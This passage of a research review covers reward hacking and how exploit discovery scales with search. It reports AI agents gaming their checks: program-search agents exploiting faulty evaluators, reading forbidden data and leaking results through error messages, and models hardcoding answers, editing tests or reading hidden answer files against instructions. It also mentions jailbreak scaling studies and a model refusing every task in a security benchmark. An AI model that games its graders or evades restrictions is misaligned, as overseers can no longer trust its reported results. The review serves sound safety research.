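These examples suggest that the reward affects which bugs a search finds at least as much as the optimizer does. They are also limited evidence about environment exploits, because a game tester gets credit for triggering any bug, while an exploit has to raise the score. An agent trained to win Tower Defense would have no reason to keep destroying its own towers to make the screen show the wrong number. The extra bugs that random play finds therefore matter more to a studio than to someone worried about reward hacking, unless a bug of this kind eventually raises the score enough to make up for the early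 losses.

People had also already found and fixed all 76 bugs, so the test cannot show whether some searches are especially good at finding bugs that people overlook.

### Two versions of reinforcement learning can differ more than evolution and reinforcement learning

Researchers who compare one evolutionary method with one gradient method can easily mistake the effects of a particular algorithm for the effects of evolution. Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and Khomh (2022), in *A Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Frameworks for Software Testing Tasks*, show how large the effects of a particular algorithm can be. They switched off the evolutionary part of Wuji and compared its reinforcement learning part with seven other setups from three software libraries. The agents explored a maze of 400 squares with 25 planted bugs, and triggered each bug by moving to a certain position. The researchers averaged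 the results over ten runs.

After 4 million steps of testing, Wuji's version of A2C had found 19% fewer bugs than the library versions of A2C and PPO. The three library versions of DQN found 88%, 92% and 98% fewer bugs than Wuji's A2C. The best DQN version therefore found about six times as many bugs as the worst, even though they use the same algorithm.

The DQN agents visited 9% to 10% of the maze's squares, compared with about 45% for A2C and PPO, possibly because A2C and PPO choose actions at random from a distribution, while DQN usually takes the action it rates highest. A DQN agent that has learned little can therefore keep making the same few moves. None of the agents reached the maze's goal, so the test measured how widely they wandered more than how well they optimized.

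DQN did poorly in the maze but found slightly more bugs than A2C in the NetEase games, so an optimizer's performance depends on the environment. Rankings also depend on the budget. Wuji's A2C found its first bugs only after about 300,000 steps, while the other setups had found some by 10,000 steps, so a 10,000-step test would have ranked it last.

### Training narrows the search

Gradient-trained agents can explore broadly at first and more narrowly as they learn. Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues (2021) observed this at the game company Electronic Arts in *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They built a small environment where agents could walk through one wall because it had no collision data. PPO agents gained reward for moving toward a goal and lost reward for moving away from it.

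After 5 million steps, the agents' positions were spread fairly evenly over the map. By the end of training, they kept to a nearly optimal route through the wall. A scripted agent never used this shortcut because it followed a *navigation mesh*, a precomputed map of where characters can walk, which had no path through the wall. Since the scripted agent had no way to try the exploit, we can learn little from this comparison about how the two kinds of agent searched.

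The same group built a similar map with five areas where an agent would get stuck. Marking where agents were when they ran out of time revealed all five. Getting stuck earns no reward, so a fully trained agent would learn to avoid these areas, and a tester who looked only at its final behavior could miss them. Walking through the wall, by contrast, earns reward, and agents do it more as they learn.

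Which kind of search looks better depends on when researchers count bugs. Counting throughout training includes every bug a search finds, while testing only the final policy favors bugs that increase reward. Bergdahl and colleagues compared several reinforcement learning algorithms by score but did not count the bugs each one found.

### When finding a bug earns a reward

Tufano, Aghajani and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of reward much more directly in *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games*. Their method, RELINE, searches for places where a game slows down. They simulated slowdowns that an agent triggered by entering any of four gates in Ms. Pac-Man or two narrow zones in CartPole, where the player balances a pole on a moving cart.

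RELINE's agents earned the usual reward for playing, plus 50 points the first time they triggered each bug in an episode (one play of the game). Eating a dot in Ms. Pac-Man earned 1 point. Ordinary agents used the same learning algorithm without the bonus. The researchers trained ten agents of each kind per game and then had each play 1,000 more episodes. Random agents played the same number. On average, the agents triggered the bugs in this many of the 1,000 episodes:

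| Bugs triggered in one episode | RELINE | Ordinary agent | Random agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, at least one of four | 971 | 700 | 24 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, all four | 879 | 25 | 1 |
| CartPole, at least one of two | 965 | 715 | 12 |
| CartPole, both | 102 | 5 | 0 |

In Ms. Pac-Man, this difference mostly reflects how often agents repeated the bugs, not whether they could find them. The ordinary agents also found every bug, triggering all four together in an average of 25 episodes. Even random play triggered at least one bug in 2.4% of episodes, so training with the bonus had plenty of chance successes to reinforce.

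Triggering both bugs in CartPole was much harder. A player has to move the cart one way and then the other without dropping the pole, which the researchers themselves found challenging. RELINE's agents triggered both bugs in 102 episodes on average, but the median was 47, so a few of the ten agents did much better than the rest. This fits the view that sampling and reward determine what a policy learns, although the difficulty of the maneuver would also explain part of the drop.

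Tufano and colleagues also tried RELINE on SuperTuxKart, a 3D racing game with no planted bugs. In 1,000 episodes each, RELINE found 173 places where the game rendered slowly, the random agent found 90, and the ordinary agent found 33. The random agent could not drive, so all the slow places it found were near the starting line, many of them far from the track. The ordinary agent could finish the race, but it found fewer slow places because it drove toward the finish and mostly stayed on the road. The random and ordinary agents found different problems, so comparing only their totals would misleadingly make random play look almost three times as good.

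None of these comparisons isolates breadth. Only RELINE received a reward for triggering bugs. It also took about 30 hours to train on SuperTuxKart, compared with 3 for the ordinary agent, for the same number of episodes.

### Scores do not show which bugs a search found

Some of the best-known comparisons between evolution and gradient methods measured scores rather than bugs. In *Deep Neuroevolution* (2017), Felipe Petroski Such and colleagues trained large neural networks with a simple genetic algorithm, which copies the best networks in a population and randomly mutates the copies. The algorithm performed about as well on Atari games as the leading gradient methods of the time. Even random search beat those methods on some games.

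That result weakens the idea that a high score always requires strong optimization. If random search can find a good policy, some randomly chosen networks are already close to one. An exploit could be equally easy to find, but the scores don't show whether any of the methods used one. A high Atari score can come from a fault in the game, as it did when an evolution strategy found the Qbert bug.

Such and colleagues also tested a deceptive maze that agents had to navigate from images. A genetic algorithm solved the maze when it selected for novelty but not when it selected for reward. An evolution strategy, DQN and A3C (a policy gradient method closely related to A2C) also failed. These results add the comparison with gradient-trained agents that the original maze experiments lacked. However, the maze had no bug, so this is only indirect evidence about exploits.

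A broad search method may also have abilities that the methods it is compared with lack. Go-Explore, an exploration algorithm for games with rare rewards, keeps an archive of places it has reached. In one version, it restores the game to one of those places and explores from there, while an ordinary agent has to play its way back from the start. If Go-Explore found more bugs, the cause could be its varied archive or its ability to return to those places without replaying the game. A fair test would give both agents the same ability to restore saved games.

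Choosing goals one at a time can waste a search's budget too. *Many-Objective Neuroevolution for Testing Games* (2025) describes this problem in Neatest, a tool that evolves networks to reach particular parts of a game's code. Neatest works on one part until it succeeds or runs out of the time set aside for that part, so it can spend a lot of effort on code that is very hard or impossible to reach. As with stepping stones, a search that pursued several goals together could keep a policy that failed at one goal but made progress on another.

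### Language models start with different knowledge

Testers are harder to compare when one is a language model, because it has already learned a lot about games and software. *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (2025) compares a language-model tester called TITAN with Wuji on 20 tasks in two commercial online games. TITAN can use the games' documents, store earlier attempts and recommend actions, whereas Wuji starts from random networks. TITAN's prior knowledge could give it an advantage even if it tried fewer kinds of behavior.

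Prior knowledge does not make bugs easy to find. *GBQA* tested models on games with planted bugs. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, found 48.39% of the bugs, though stronger models have since succeeded it. That percentage is about twice Wuji's for the NetEase bugs, but the games and bugs were different, so the two figures do not show which tester is better.

In their comparison of training methods, Qiu and colleagues avoided this problem by starting every run from the same language model. They rewarded short answers. The evolution strategy tested more policies than GRPO, yet only GRPO learned to exploit the reward. This counts against a simple version of the breadth view, in which testing more policies always uncovers more exploits.

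The experiment did not count distinct exploits. A closer test would train the same model with both methods, using the same number of rollouts, on programming tasks with several known bugs in the grader. It would record which bugs the rollouts triggered and which the final model used. An evolution strategy might trigger more bugs during training but learn to exploit fewer of them.

### Evolutionary program search can spread a single discovery

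In *evolutionary program search*, a language model writes or edits programs, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the search keeps good ones for the model to build on. The model's parameters need not change. The search can therefore keep an exploit after finding it once, as MAP-Elites can.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve, a program search system from Google DeepMind, repeatedly exploited faulty evaluators while working on mathematics problems. Some evaluators checked a condition at a finite number of points when it was supposed to hold everywhere. For example, if a function must never fall below zero but the evaluator checks only whole numbers, a function that is negative at 2.5 can pass and outscore every valid answer. The paper shows that program search can find such gaps, but it does not compare AlphaEvolve with reinforcement learning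 on the same evaluators.

In a more detailed 2026 audit, *AgenticEvolve*, Peng, Lan and colleagues ran program searches with three *islands*, partly separate searches that periodically share their best programs. A language-model agent ran each island and could carry out its own experiments between official evaluations. For comparison, they removed the agents' ability to experiment in some runs and also tested OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve.

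The audit covered 90 runs on two tasks, packing items into bins and scheduling jobs in a workshop. None of the runs gained access to the evaluator or the hidden test cases. Error messages from 120 of the 131 failed evaluations revealed where the evaluator was stored, but no program tried to use that location.

Some agents looked for other ways around the rules. In three experiments, agents tried to reconstruct the hidden test cases from random seeds or reported scores. All three attempts failed, although one agent wrongly concluded that it had succeeded. In two bin-packing runs without the experiment tool, agents wrote programs that deliberately failed and returned information in the error message. One of these programs tested about 150 packing rules on made-up data and returned their ranking, which gave the agent the results of experiments it was not supposed to be able to run. This is arguably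 an environment exploit, even though the agent never saw the hidden test cases and the failed submission used up part of its budget.

A more serious exploit occurred in a separate set of runs, in which agents had to find equations that fit data. One problem modeled population growth with a repeating cycle. The evaluator's fitting routine could not find the right frequency from its usual starting point, so even programs with the correct form of equation scored very badly. An error message on one island revealed the evaluator's location. Later programs on that island searched the task's files, loaded training data they were not supposed to see, and used error messages to return calculations based on that data. The frequency they found then reached the other two islands when the islands exchanged programs.

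Here a population clearly helped spread the discovery, though not make it. One island found the data, and the others could use the answer without finding the data themselves. A policy gradient method would probably have needed many such successes before it read the file regularly.

The difficulty of solving the task honestly probably mattered too. Agents with a tool that let them use the data and run experiments solved the same problem within one or two submissions per island, by trying a range of frequencies and keeping the one that fit best. The agent that broke the rules had no such tool, and its honest submissions were earning almost nothing. Peng and colleagues then restricted the error messages, blocked programs from opening files and repeated the runs without the tool. This time an agent submitted one guess after another until it reached a frequency that was accurate enough, on its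 107th submission.

Access to error messages may explain some of the differences between systems. The island agents saw the error after each failed submission, while OpenEvolve's model saw it only if the search later chose the failed program as a starting point. The audit describes no attempts by OpenEvolve to send information out through error messages, but OpenEvolve's model had fewer chances to learn that this was possible.

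Peng and colleagues did not run their system without exchange between islands, and they ran each equation problem only once per method. Doing both would take fairly few resources and would help in studying breadth. Researchers could restore the old error messages and compare three connected islands with three isolated ones to measure how often an exploit appears and how often it spreads. A third version with one island and three times as many submissions would show whether separate searches find more exploits than one long search on the same budget.

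## Does the number of exploits found grow predictably with search?

An environment can have many bugs, some of them easy to hit and others extremely rare. If bug i has a probability pᵢ of turning up in one rollout, summing the single-bug discovery formula over all the bugs gives the expected number found in n independent rollouts:

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

Suppose an environment has ten bugs. Each rollout has a 1 in 10 chance of finding the first, a 1 in 100 chance of finding the second, and so on down to 1 in ten billion for the tenth. After 1,000 rollouts, a search has almost certainly found the first two. It has a 63% chance of having found the third, a 10% chance for the fourth and a 1% chance for the fifth, so the expected total is about 2.7 bugs. After 10,000 rollouts, it has almost certainly found the first three and has a 63% chance of having found the fourth, and the expected total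 is about 3.7. Each tenfold increase in search adds about one bug until the list runs out.

This growth is easy to predict if you know how likely each bug is to be found, but a tester sees only the bugs found so far and has to guess at the others.

### How the spread of probabilities shapes the curve

The curve looks very different if the ten bugs have other probabilities. This table gives the expected number found for three possible lists:

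| Rollouts | Each bug ten times rarer than the last | All ten at 1 in 10,000 | Five at 1 in 100, five at 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| 100,000 | 4.7 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 million | 5.7 | 10.0 | 5.5 |
| 10 million | 6.7 | 10.0 | 8.2 |
| 100 million | 7.7 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

In the last column, a tester who stopped at 100,000 rollouts would have seen no new bugs for a long time and might conclude that only five existed. Microsoft Research's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* (2014) uses a similar two-group case to argue that nobody can predict how many bugs a search will eventually find. The second group has no visible effect on the curve until the search is large enough to start finding its bugs, so better extrapolation would not help.

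A fourth possibility is a *power law*, in which the share of bugs not yet found falls by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in search. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains when this happens. It starts from a puzzle about language models that get many attempts at each problem. The chance that all k attempts at a single problem fail shrinks exponentially with k, yet earlier studies had found that the average success rate over a whole set of problems improves much more slowly, as a power law.

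This happens because a few very hard problems dominate the average once the model has solved the others. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts falls as k⁻ᵇ for large k if the density of problems with success probability p is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹ near zero. Under mild conditions, the reverse is also true. If probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, b is 1 and the unsolved share is 1/(k + 1). If b is 0.3, each tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves the unsolved share.

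They checked this on two existing datasets, one of models attempting 128 mathematics problems and one of *jailbreaks* (attempts to get past a model's safety training) on 159 harmful requests. Most models had the predicted spread of probabilities. The exception was Llama 3 8B, which was jailbroken on every request within the sampling budget. It had no group of very hard requests, and its curve fell faster than any power law.

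Schaeffer and colleagues also showed that one can forecast the curve by estimating the spread of probabilities and calculating the effect of more attempts. On artificial data with a known answer, this gave about a tenth of the error of fitting a line directly to the success rates. But they knew the total number of problems, including those that no attempt had solved, whereas someone looking for bugs does not know how many remain. Schaeffer and colleagues also suspect that power laws appear partly because benchmark designers choose problems with a range of difficulty. Nobody chooses the bugs in a simulator that way, so there is less reason to expect a power law there.

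### Each new bug costs exponentially more

Fuzzing means testing software automatically with large numbers of generated inputs. It is a good source of real data on how discoveries grow with search, because a fuzzer can run for months and a crash is easy to detect. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, collected over four CPU-years of data from nearly 300 open-source programs using two popular fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL. Both keep any input that reaches new code and modify it further, much as novelty search keeps new behaviors.

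Böhme and Falk found that finding linearly more bugs required exponentially more machines. If a hundredfold increase in machines finds five new bugs, the next hundredfold increase should find at most about five more. On a set of 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, a straight line on a logarithmic scale explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the number found. This matches the first column of the table, where each bug is rarer than the last by a constant factor. The pattern would not hold if all the bugs were equally rare.

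Böhme and Falk simulated the extra machines by running the fuzzers at normal speed and dividing the recorded times, so that a bug found after 64 minutes on one machine counted as found after one minute on 64 machines. This assumes that the machines share everything they learn instantly and without overhead. Dividing the times also guarantees one of the paper's other results, that twice as many machines find the same bugs in half the time. The data do establish that the number of bugs grew with the logarithm of the number of inputs.

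The bug counts also combine results from many programs. LibFuzzer stops at the first crash, so each program could contribute at most one bug per run. The steady growth may therefore occur because some programs are much harder to crash than others, and the bug count within a single program might grow differently.

Böhme and Falk measured *coverage*, the amount of code that the inputs reach, within single programs. LibFuzzer's coverage followed the logarithmic pattern closely in most of them. AFL's results were less regular. In the network tool Wireshark, 64 simulated machines covered no more code than eight did. In libxml2, a library for reading XML files, coverage suddenly started growing faster. When they extended those runs to three months, they found two phases. Each phase fitted a straight line almost perfectly, but a line fitted to the first would not have predicted the second.

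While a particular bug is still unlikely to turn up, though, doubling the number of inputs nearly doubles the chance of finding it. So if a training environment has a known rare bug, ten times as many rollouts should make it almost ten times as likely to appear, even if the same increase adds only one or two bugs to the total found.

Language model agents that look for security flaws have also gained little from extra time in at least one test. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) let agents exceed the benchmark's usual limits of 20 minutes and $5 per attempt. Of the 139 attempts that ran, eight succeeded, but five of those eight finished within the usual limits. Seven of the ten tasks remained unsolved. These numbers are too small to fit a curve to, and they exclude GPT-6 Astra, which refused every task.

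### Twelve fuzzers for a month, or one for a year

The formula treats pᵢ as a property of the bug, but pᵢ also depends on the searcher. Microsoft Research's analysis argues that it depends more on the fuzzer than on the product. As evidence, it cites a common experience among testers, in which a team runs a sophisticated fuzzer for millions of iterations until it stops finding anything, and then someone finds many new bugs with five lines of Python. If the bugs had only been rare, the new script should have missed them too. The analysis concludes that twelve different fuzzers running for a month should find more good bugs than one fuzzer running for a year.

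This was an argument rather than an experiment, but the ten-bug list shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a fuzzer makes 1,000 attempts in a month and finds 2.7 bugs on average. Running it for a year gives 12,000 attempts and about 3.8 bugs. Now suppose twelve fuzzers each have the same ten probabilities, but randomly assigned to the bugs, so a bug that is very rare for one fuzzer may be common for another. Each fuzzer has about a 27% chance of finding a given bug. The chance that all twelve miss it is 0.73¹², or about 2%, so together they find about 9.8 of the ten bugs in a month.

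If all twelve fuzzers had the same probability of finding any given bug, they would find 3.8 bugs, as many as one fuzzer in a year. Real fuzzers probably fall between these extremes, because some bugs are hard for every method to find. Adding searchers therefore helps to the extent that they differ in what they can easily find.

Separate searchers can also do worse when they don't share what they find. Böhme and Falk ran a preliminary test with up to 32 fuzzers in parallel. When each fuzzer kept its own collection of useful inputs, the group covered little more code than fuzzers that ignored coverage. Fuzzers that shared one collection covered far more. Inputs that reach new code help a fuzzer reach other code, and an isolated fuzzer has to find each of these inputs itself. A good design might therefore combine different kinds of searcher with a shared archive, although this test measured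 coverage rather than bugs.

The size of a language model also changes the probabilities. *VulnGym* (2026) tested whether four Qwen3.5 models could find known vulnerabilities in real software projects. The models with 2 and 4 billion parameters found only vulnerabilities in the easiest group. The 9-billion-parameter model also found some of medium difficulty, and only the 27-billion-parameter model found any in the hardest group. A small model might eventually find a hard vulnerability with more attempts, but its earlier results would provide little basis for predicting that. Larger models did not always do better, since the 4-billion-parameter model outperformed the 9-billion-parameter one on the easiest group.

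Testers face the same difficulty when they estimate what they have missed. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which ecologists use for undiscovered species, estimates the chance that the next sample will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of samples. If 10,000 rollouts include three exploits that appeared only once each, the estimated chance that the next rollout shows a new one is about 3 in 10,000. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) proposes using this figure in security certificates, but only for attackers whose resources and fuzzer efficiency are similar to the tester's or lower. In a training run, the policy may soon become a better searcher than the one the developers used for testing.

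### Predicting how much true reward is lost

Another way to measure the effect of search is by how much it lowers true reward. The best-known formulas for this come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), a study of *reward models*, which are neural networks that learn to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human judgments are expensive, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people to define the true reward. They then used its choices to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies.

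They then raised the proxy reward in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, an unchanged policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, they trained the policy itself with PPO. The gain in true reward, R, followed a different formula for each:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here d measures how far optimization has moved the distribution of answers. It is the square root of the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. α describes how quickly true reward rises at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it as d grows. Both can depend on the proxy's size and the amount of its training data. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d grows very slowly with the number of samples, n.

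Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. With best-of-n, true reward peaks at a gain of 1.25 when d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples. Beyond that point, choosing from more samples makes the chosen answer worse, and the gain returns to zero at d = 5.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so they could also predict the peak true reward for proxies of different sizes. The size of the policy mattered much less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but the gap between proxy and true reward was almost the same. In contrast, Pan and colleagues found that larger models often did worse on the true reward, though Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes.

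d is not a fair measure of optimization strength across methods. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n for the same improvement, partly because a policy can change in ways that do not affect its reward. The methods looked more alike when compared at the same proxy reward. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and true reward at first, but its true reward reached a higher peak.

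None of this measures the number of exploits. True reward could fall because the policy found one very profitable flaw or hundreds of small ones. The smoothness may also come from averaging over many prompts. If the policy switched abruptly to a bad answer on each prompt, but at different times, the average would still fall gradually. A simulator with one serious bug has no such averaging, which may explain the sudden drops Pan and colleagues saw.

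Some newer methods train a policy directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of the true reward. A simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact shape of the curve is still uncertain.

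Gao and colleagues had not found a clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the largest KL divergence allowed, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The gain is limited by the smaller of two quantities, how far the policy is allowed to move and log M, where M is the number of comparisons the proxy has learned from. Letting the policy move further helps only if the proxy has learned from enough comparisons. Otherwise, the policy risks exploiting the proxy's errors. If log M is the limit and the gain is exactly proportional to its square root, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the gain by only about 40%.

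Aouad and colleagues tested the rule over that range, and it explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak true reward. But they used best-of-n and a related method that gives more weight to high-scoring answers from a fixed policy. They did not train a policy, so it is unclear how well the rule describes reinforcement learning in practice.

Gao and colleagues also warned that their formulas might fail for more capable systems, because deliberate manipulation of the proxy could break the trends. The policies they studied were not powerful enough to do this. The warning matters more for current language models, some of which write about exploiting a grader before they do so.

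### Forecasting rare behavior from small samples

Developers can also try to forecast how often a known kind of bad behavior will occur. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, asked how a test with a few hundred queries could predict what would happen when users sent many thousands. A query's *elicitation probability* is the chance that it produces the behavior in one response. Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the researchers extrapolated those:

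1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every query in a small test.
2. Convert each one to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between them and the logarithm of how rare such a score is.
4. Extend the line to estimate the highest score in a much larger set of queries.

For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 10⁻⁶ probability of producing a behavior, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ probability. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If the line holds, the exponent shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, which gives a probability of about 1 in 460 for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and 1 in 60 for the riskiest of 100,000. A behavior that looks negligible in the test could then be fairly common for the riskiest query in a large deployment.

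The method was tested mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. Forecasts from 900 queries of the highest probability among 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the correct value in 86% of cases. Across all the sizes tested, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk about a third of the time, compared with nearly three-quarters for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

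The forecasts can also help choose between two searchers. A tester with a fixed budget could generate many queries with a cheap model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, or fewer with the more expensive Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one example, Sonnet's queries were more effective and improved faster with each extra query, but the forecast correctly showed that ten times as many queries from Haiku would do better. Across 223 such choices, the forecasts identified the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. They were right 79% of the time when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100. Few studies have tried to predict whether more attempts or a stronger searcher will work better, and this one was only moderately successful.

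A similar method might work for environment exploits, with training tasks in place of queries. A developer could measure how often a model overwrites the tests on each of 900 programming tasks, then estimate the highest rate it would reach on any of 90,000. This would take a lot of computation, because whether a program fools a grader depends on the whole program, so the developer would have to sample many attempts per task. Jones and colleagues could usually avoid such sampling by calculating the probability of a specific harmful response directly, even when it was tiny. Forecasts were still fairly accurate in a smaller experiment that did use repeated sampling.

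The developer would also need to know which exploit to look for. Jones and colleagues specified each behavior in advance, drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, and kept the model fixed. They did not test users who adapt their queries to what works, roughly as a policy does during reinforcement learning.

### Skill can rise smoothly while scores do not

In the Google DeepMind study *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (October 2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues set out to predict the results of large reinforcement learning runs from small ones. They trained agents with A2C on two games whose levels change from one play to the next: Starpilot, in which the player flies a spaceship, and Craftax, in which the player explores, fights and gathers resources.

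Average reward per game, the obvious measure, did not extrapolate well. In Craftax, it did not fit a straight line even over the small runs. The researchers therefore used the *Elo rating* from chess. They had every agent play the same 1,024 versions of a game and counted each version as a match won by the agent with the higher score. Ratings rose by about 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for each tenfold increase in compute. An agent with ten times the compute of another should therefore beat it in roughly 80% of matches.

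The researchers fitted this trend to runs of up to 10¹⁷ calculations and used it to predict the ratings at 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹. Both predictions were too high, by the equivalent of about 6 percentage points in the expected share of wins at 10¹⁸ and about 11 points at 10¹⁹.

The rating is smooth partly because it ignores how much an agent wins by. This makes it a poor way to detect exploits, which often show up as an enormous score. The Qbert agent that exploited the blinking platforms probably did so in eight of its 30 test games. Suppose it played an ordinary agent that never found the bug but beat it in half of the other 22 games. The Qbert agent would win 19 of 30 matches, a lead of only about 95 rating points, which is less than half the gain from a tenfold increase in compute in Starpilot. Its average score, however, was about 16 times that of the next-best run.

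A smooth trend can hide a change of strategy, even a legitimate one. In Craftax, agents first learned to fight enemies. With around three times as much compute, they learned to enter a dungeon and mostly stopped fighting. During this change, a smaller model did better than a larger one that was ahead both before and after. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the smaller model benefited because it saw more of the game for the same compute and could reuse capacity it no longer needed for fighting. They conclude that a single scaling law is unlikely to hold for every environment. They tested only one training algorithm, so other optimizers may follow different trends.

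### Why a searcher that learns is harder to forecast

Researchers have had some success predicting how many bugs a search finds, how much true reward is lost, and how often a known behavior occurs. None of these methods can identify an exploit that nobody has seen or predict how much damage it would do. The many-bug formula counts every bug equally, and a bug's rarity does not indicate how much damage it does. The one-in-a-million bug on the ten-bug list might display the wrong number on the screen, or it might be worth a million points.

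The forecasts also mostly assume that the probabilities stay fixed while the search runs. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018), which applies species-counting methods to software testing, depends on this assumption for most of its estimates. The assumption holds exactly for best-of-n sampling, where the policy never changes, but only roughly for a fuzzer that builds on earlier inputs. Böhme and Falk still found regular growth with such fuzzers, perhaps because they keep looking for new code and nothing steers them back to bugs they have already found.

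A policy gradient method raises the probability of a bug that earns reward as the search proceeds. Repeats of that bug can leave fewer rollouts for finding others. Suppose one exploit comes to fill 99% of rollouts and the remaining 1% behave as before. A million further rollouts then explore only as much as 10,000 did earlier, and the expected number of bugs they find on the ten-bug list falls from 5.7 to 3.7.

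Learning can also increase the number of exploits found. Once a policy learns to finish the first level of a game, the probability of triggering a bug on the second may jump from zero to one in a hundred. A curve fitted before this change would not account for the bugs that the new skill makes possible.

One partial solution is to save the policy at regular intervals and sample from each saved version without training it further. Each version's probabilities are then fixed, so Good–Turing estimates and the methods of Jones and colleagues apply to it. Forecasting what the next version will do requires a model of how training changes the probabilities. The simulator in *SimHack* is one such model, but it covers only known exploits.

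## Do more capable language models exploit their environments more?

Evidence from 2026 shows that stronger language models exploit their environments less than weaker ones on some tests and more on others. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Rogero, 2026), also describes the results as mixed.

Much of the disagreement comes from what the tests measure. A model's propensity to produce an exploit, which is one factor in exposure, depends on its ability to find the exploit and its tendency to use what it finds. Suppose one model notices a working exploit in 20% of attempts and uses it half the time, so its propensity is 10%. A stronger model notices the exploit in 90% of attempts but uses it only 5% of the time, so its propensity is 4.5%. The stronger model looks safer, but it could exploit the environment in 90% of attempts if a new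 prompt or further training removed its reluctance.

### Separating ability from tendency

Testing a model both with and without a request for exploits can separate its ability to exploit from its tendency to do so. In EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiment, which used this method, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B had similar ability, but GPT-OSS, the smaller model, had a much stronger tendency to exploit without being asked.

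Most benchmarks lack this comparison. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily hardcode the expected answers or edit the test files. Nearly any current coding agent can do that, so the benchmark mainly measures propensity. ImpossibleBench uses tests that contradict the task description, so that only an exploit can pass. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) classifies ImpossibleBench as a test of capability, while ImpossibleBench's subtitle describes it as a measure of propensity. It measures both, because a model passes only if it can find a way to cheat and is willing to use it.

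Changing the instructions is another way to isolate tendency, since telling a model not to cheat does not make it less able to. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported that models exploited bugs in scoring code even though they could tell that users did not want this. On one task, reward hacking occurred in 80% of attempts with the original prompt, 80% when the prompt asked the model not to cheat, and 95% when it asked for methods the designer probably intended. All the reported rates are multiples of 5%, so the samples may have been too small to show which wording was worse.

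Instructions had a clearer effect on the text games in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. Models exploited the games less when instructed to follow the rules, and less still when explicitly forbidden to use hacks, but some exploitation remained. Telling the models that they would be replaced if they lost made little difference, though Claude and Gemini models exploited the games less.

### When the exploit is harder to find

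The same researchers varied how hard an exploit was to find. The models played Wordle, a word-guessing game, with access to files that included the answer. At the easiest of six levels, the prompt told the model where the answer was. At the next level, the model had to list the files in its home folder. At later levels, the answer was in deeper folders with more decoys, and at the hardest level it was encrypted, with the key stored elsewhere. Each model played 30 times at each level.

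Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 always read the answer when the prompt gave its location, but never did so at any harder level. The other three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, exploited the game less and less as the answer became harder to reach.

A model that can play Wordle through software tools can surely list the files in a folder, so Qwen and Kimi probably failed at the second level because they did not look for the answer. Ability and tendency are therefore harder to separate than the formula above suggests, because finding an exploit often depends on an inclination to explore. A more capable model that explores more thoroughly will find more exploits even if it has no particular tendency to cheat.

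In another experiment, models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones. They often needed several games to discover the answer file, but after using it once, they almost always used it again. The researchers call this "addictive", but a simpler explanation is that the models remembered where the file was and no longer had to search for it. The repeated use suggests that, in those runs, the main reason models rarely used the file at first was that they had not yet found it.

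The study also ranked 12 models on 21 games with four kinds of exploit. Their average exploit rates ranged from 8.5% to 28.5% and had little relation to skill. The correlation between exploit rate and skill, measured as the share of games won without exploits, works out to about 0.3, or about 0.1 without the weakest player, Gemma 4 31B. GPT-5.4 and its smaller version, GPT-5.4-mini, had similar rates of 8.5% and 10%.

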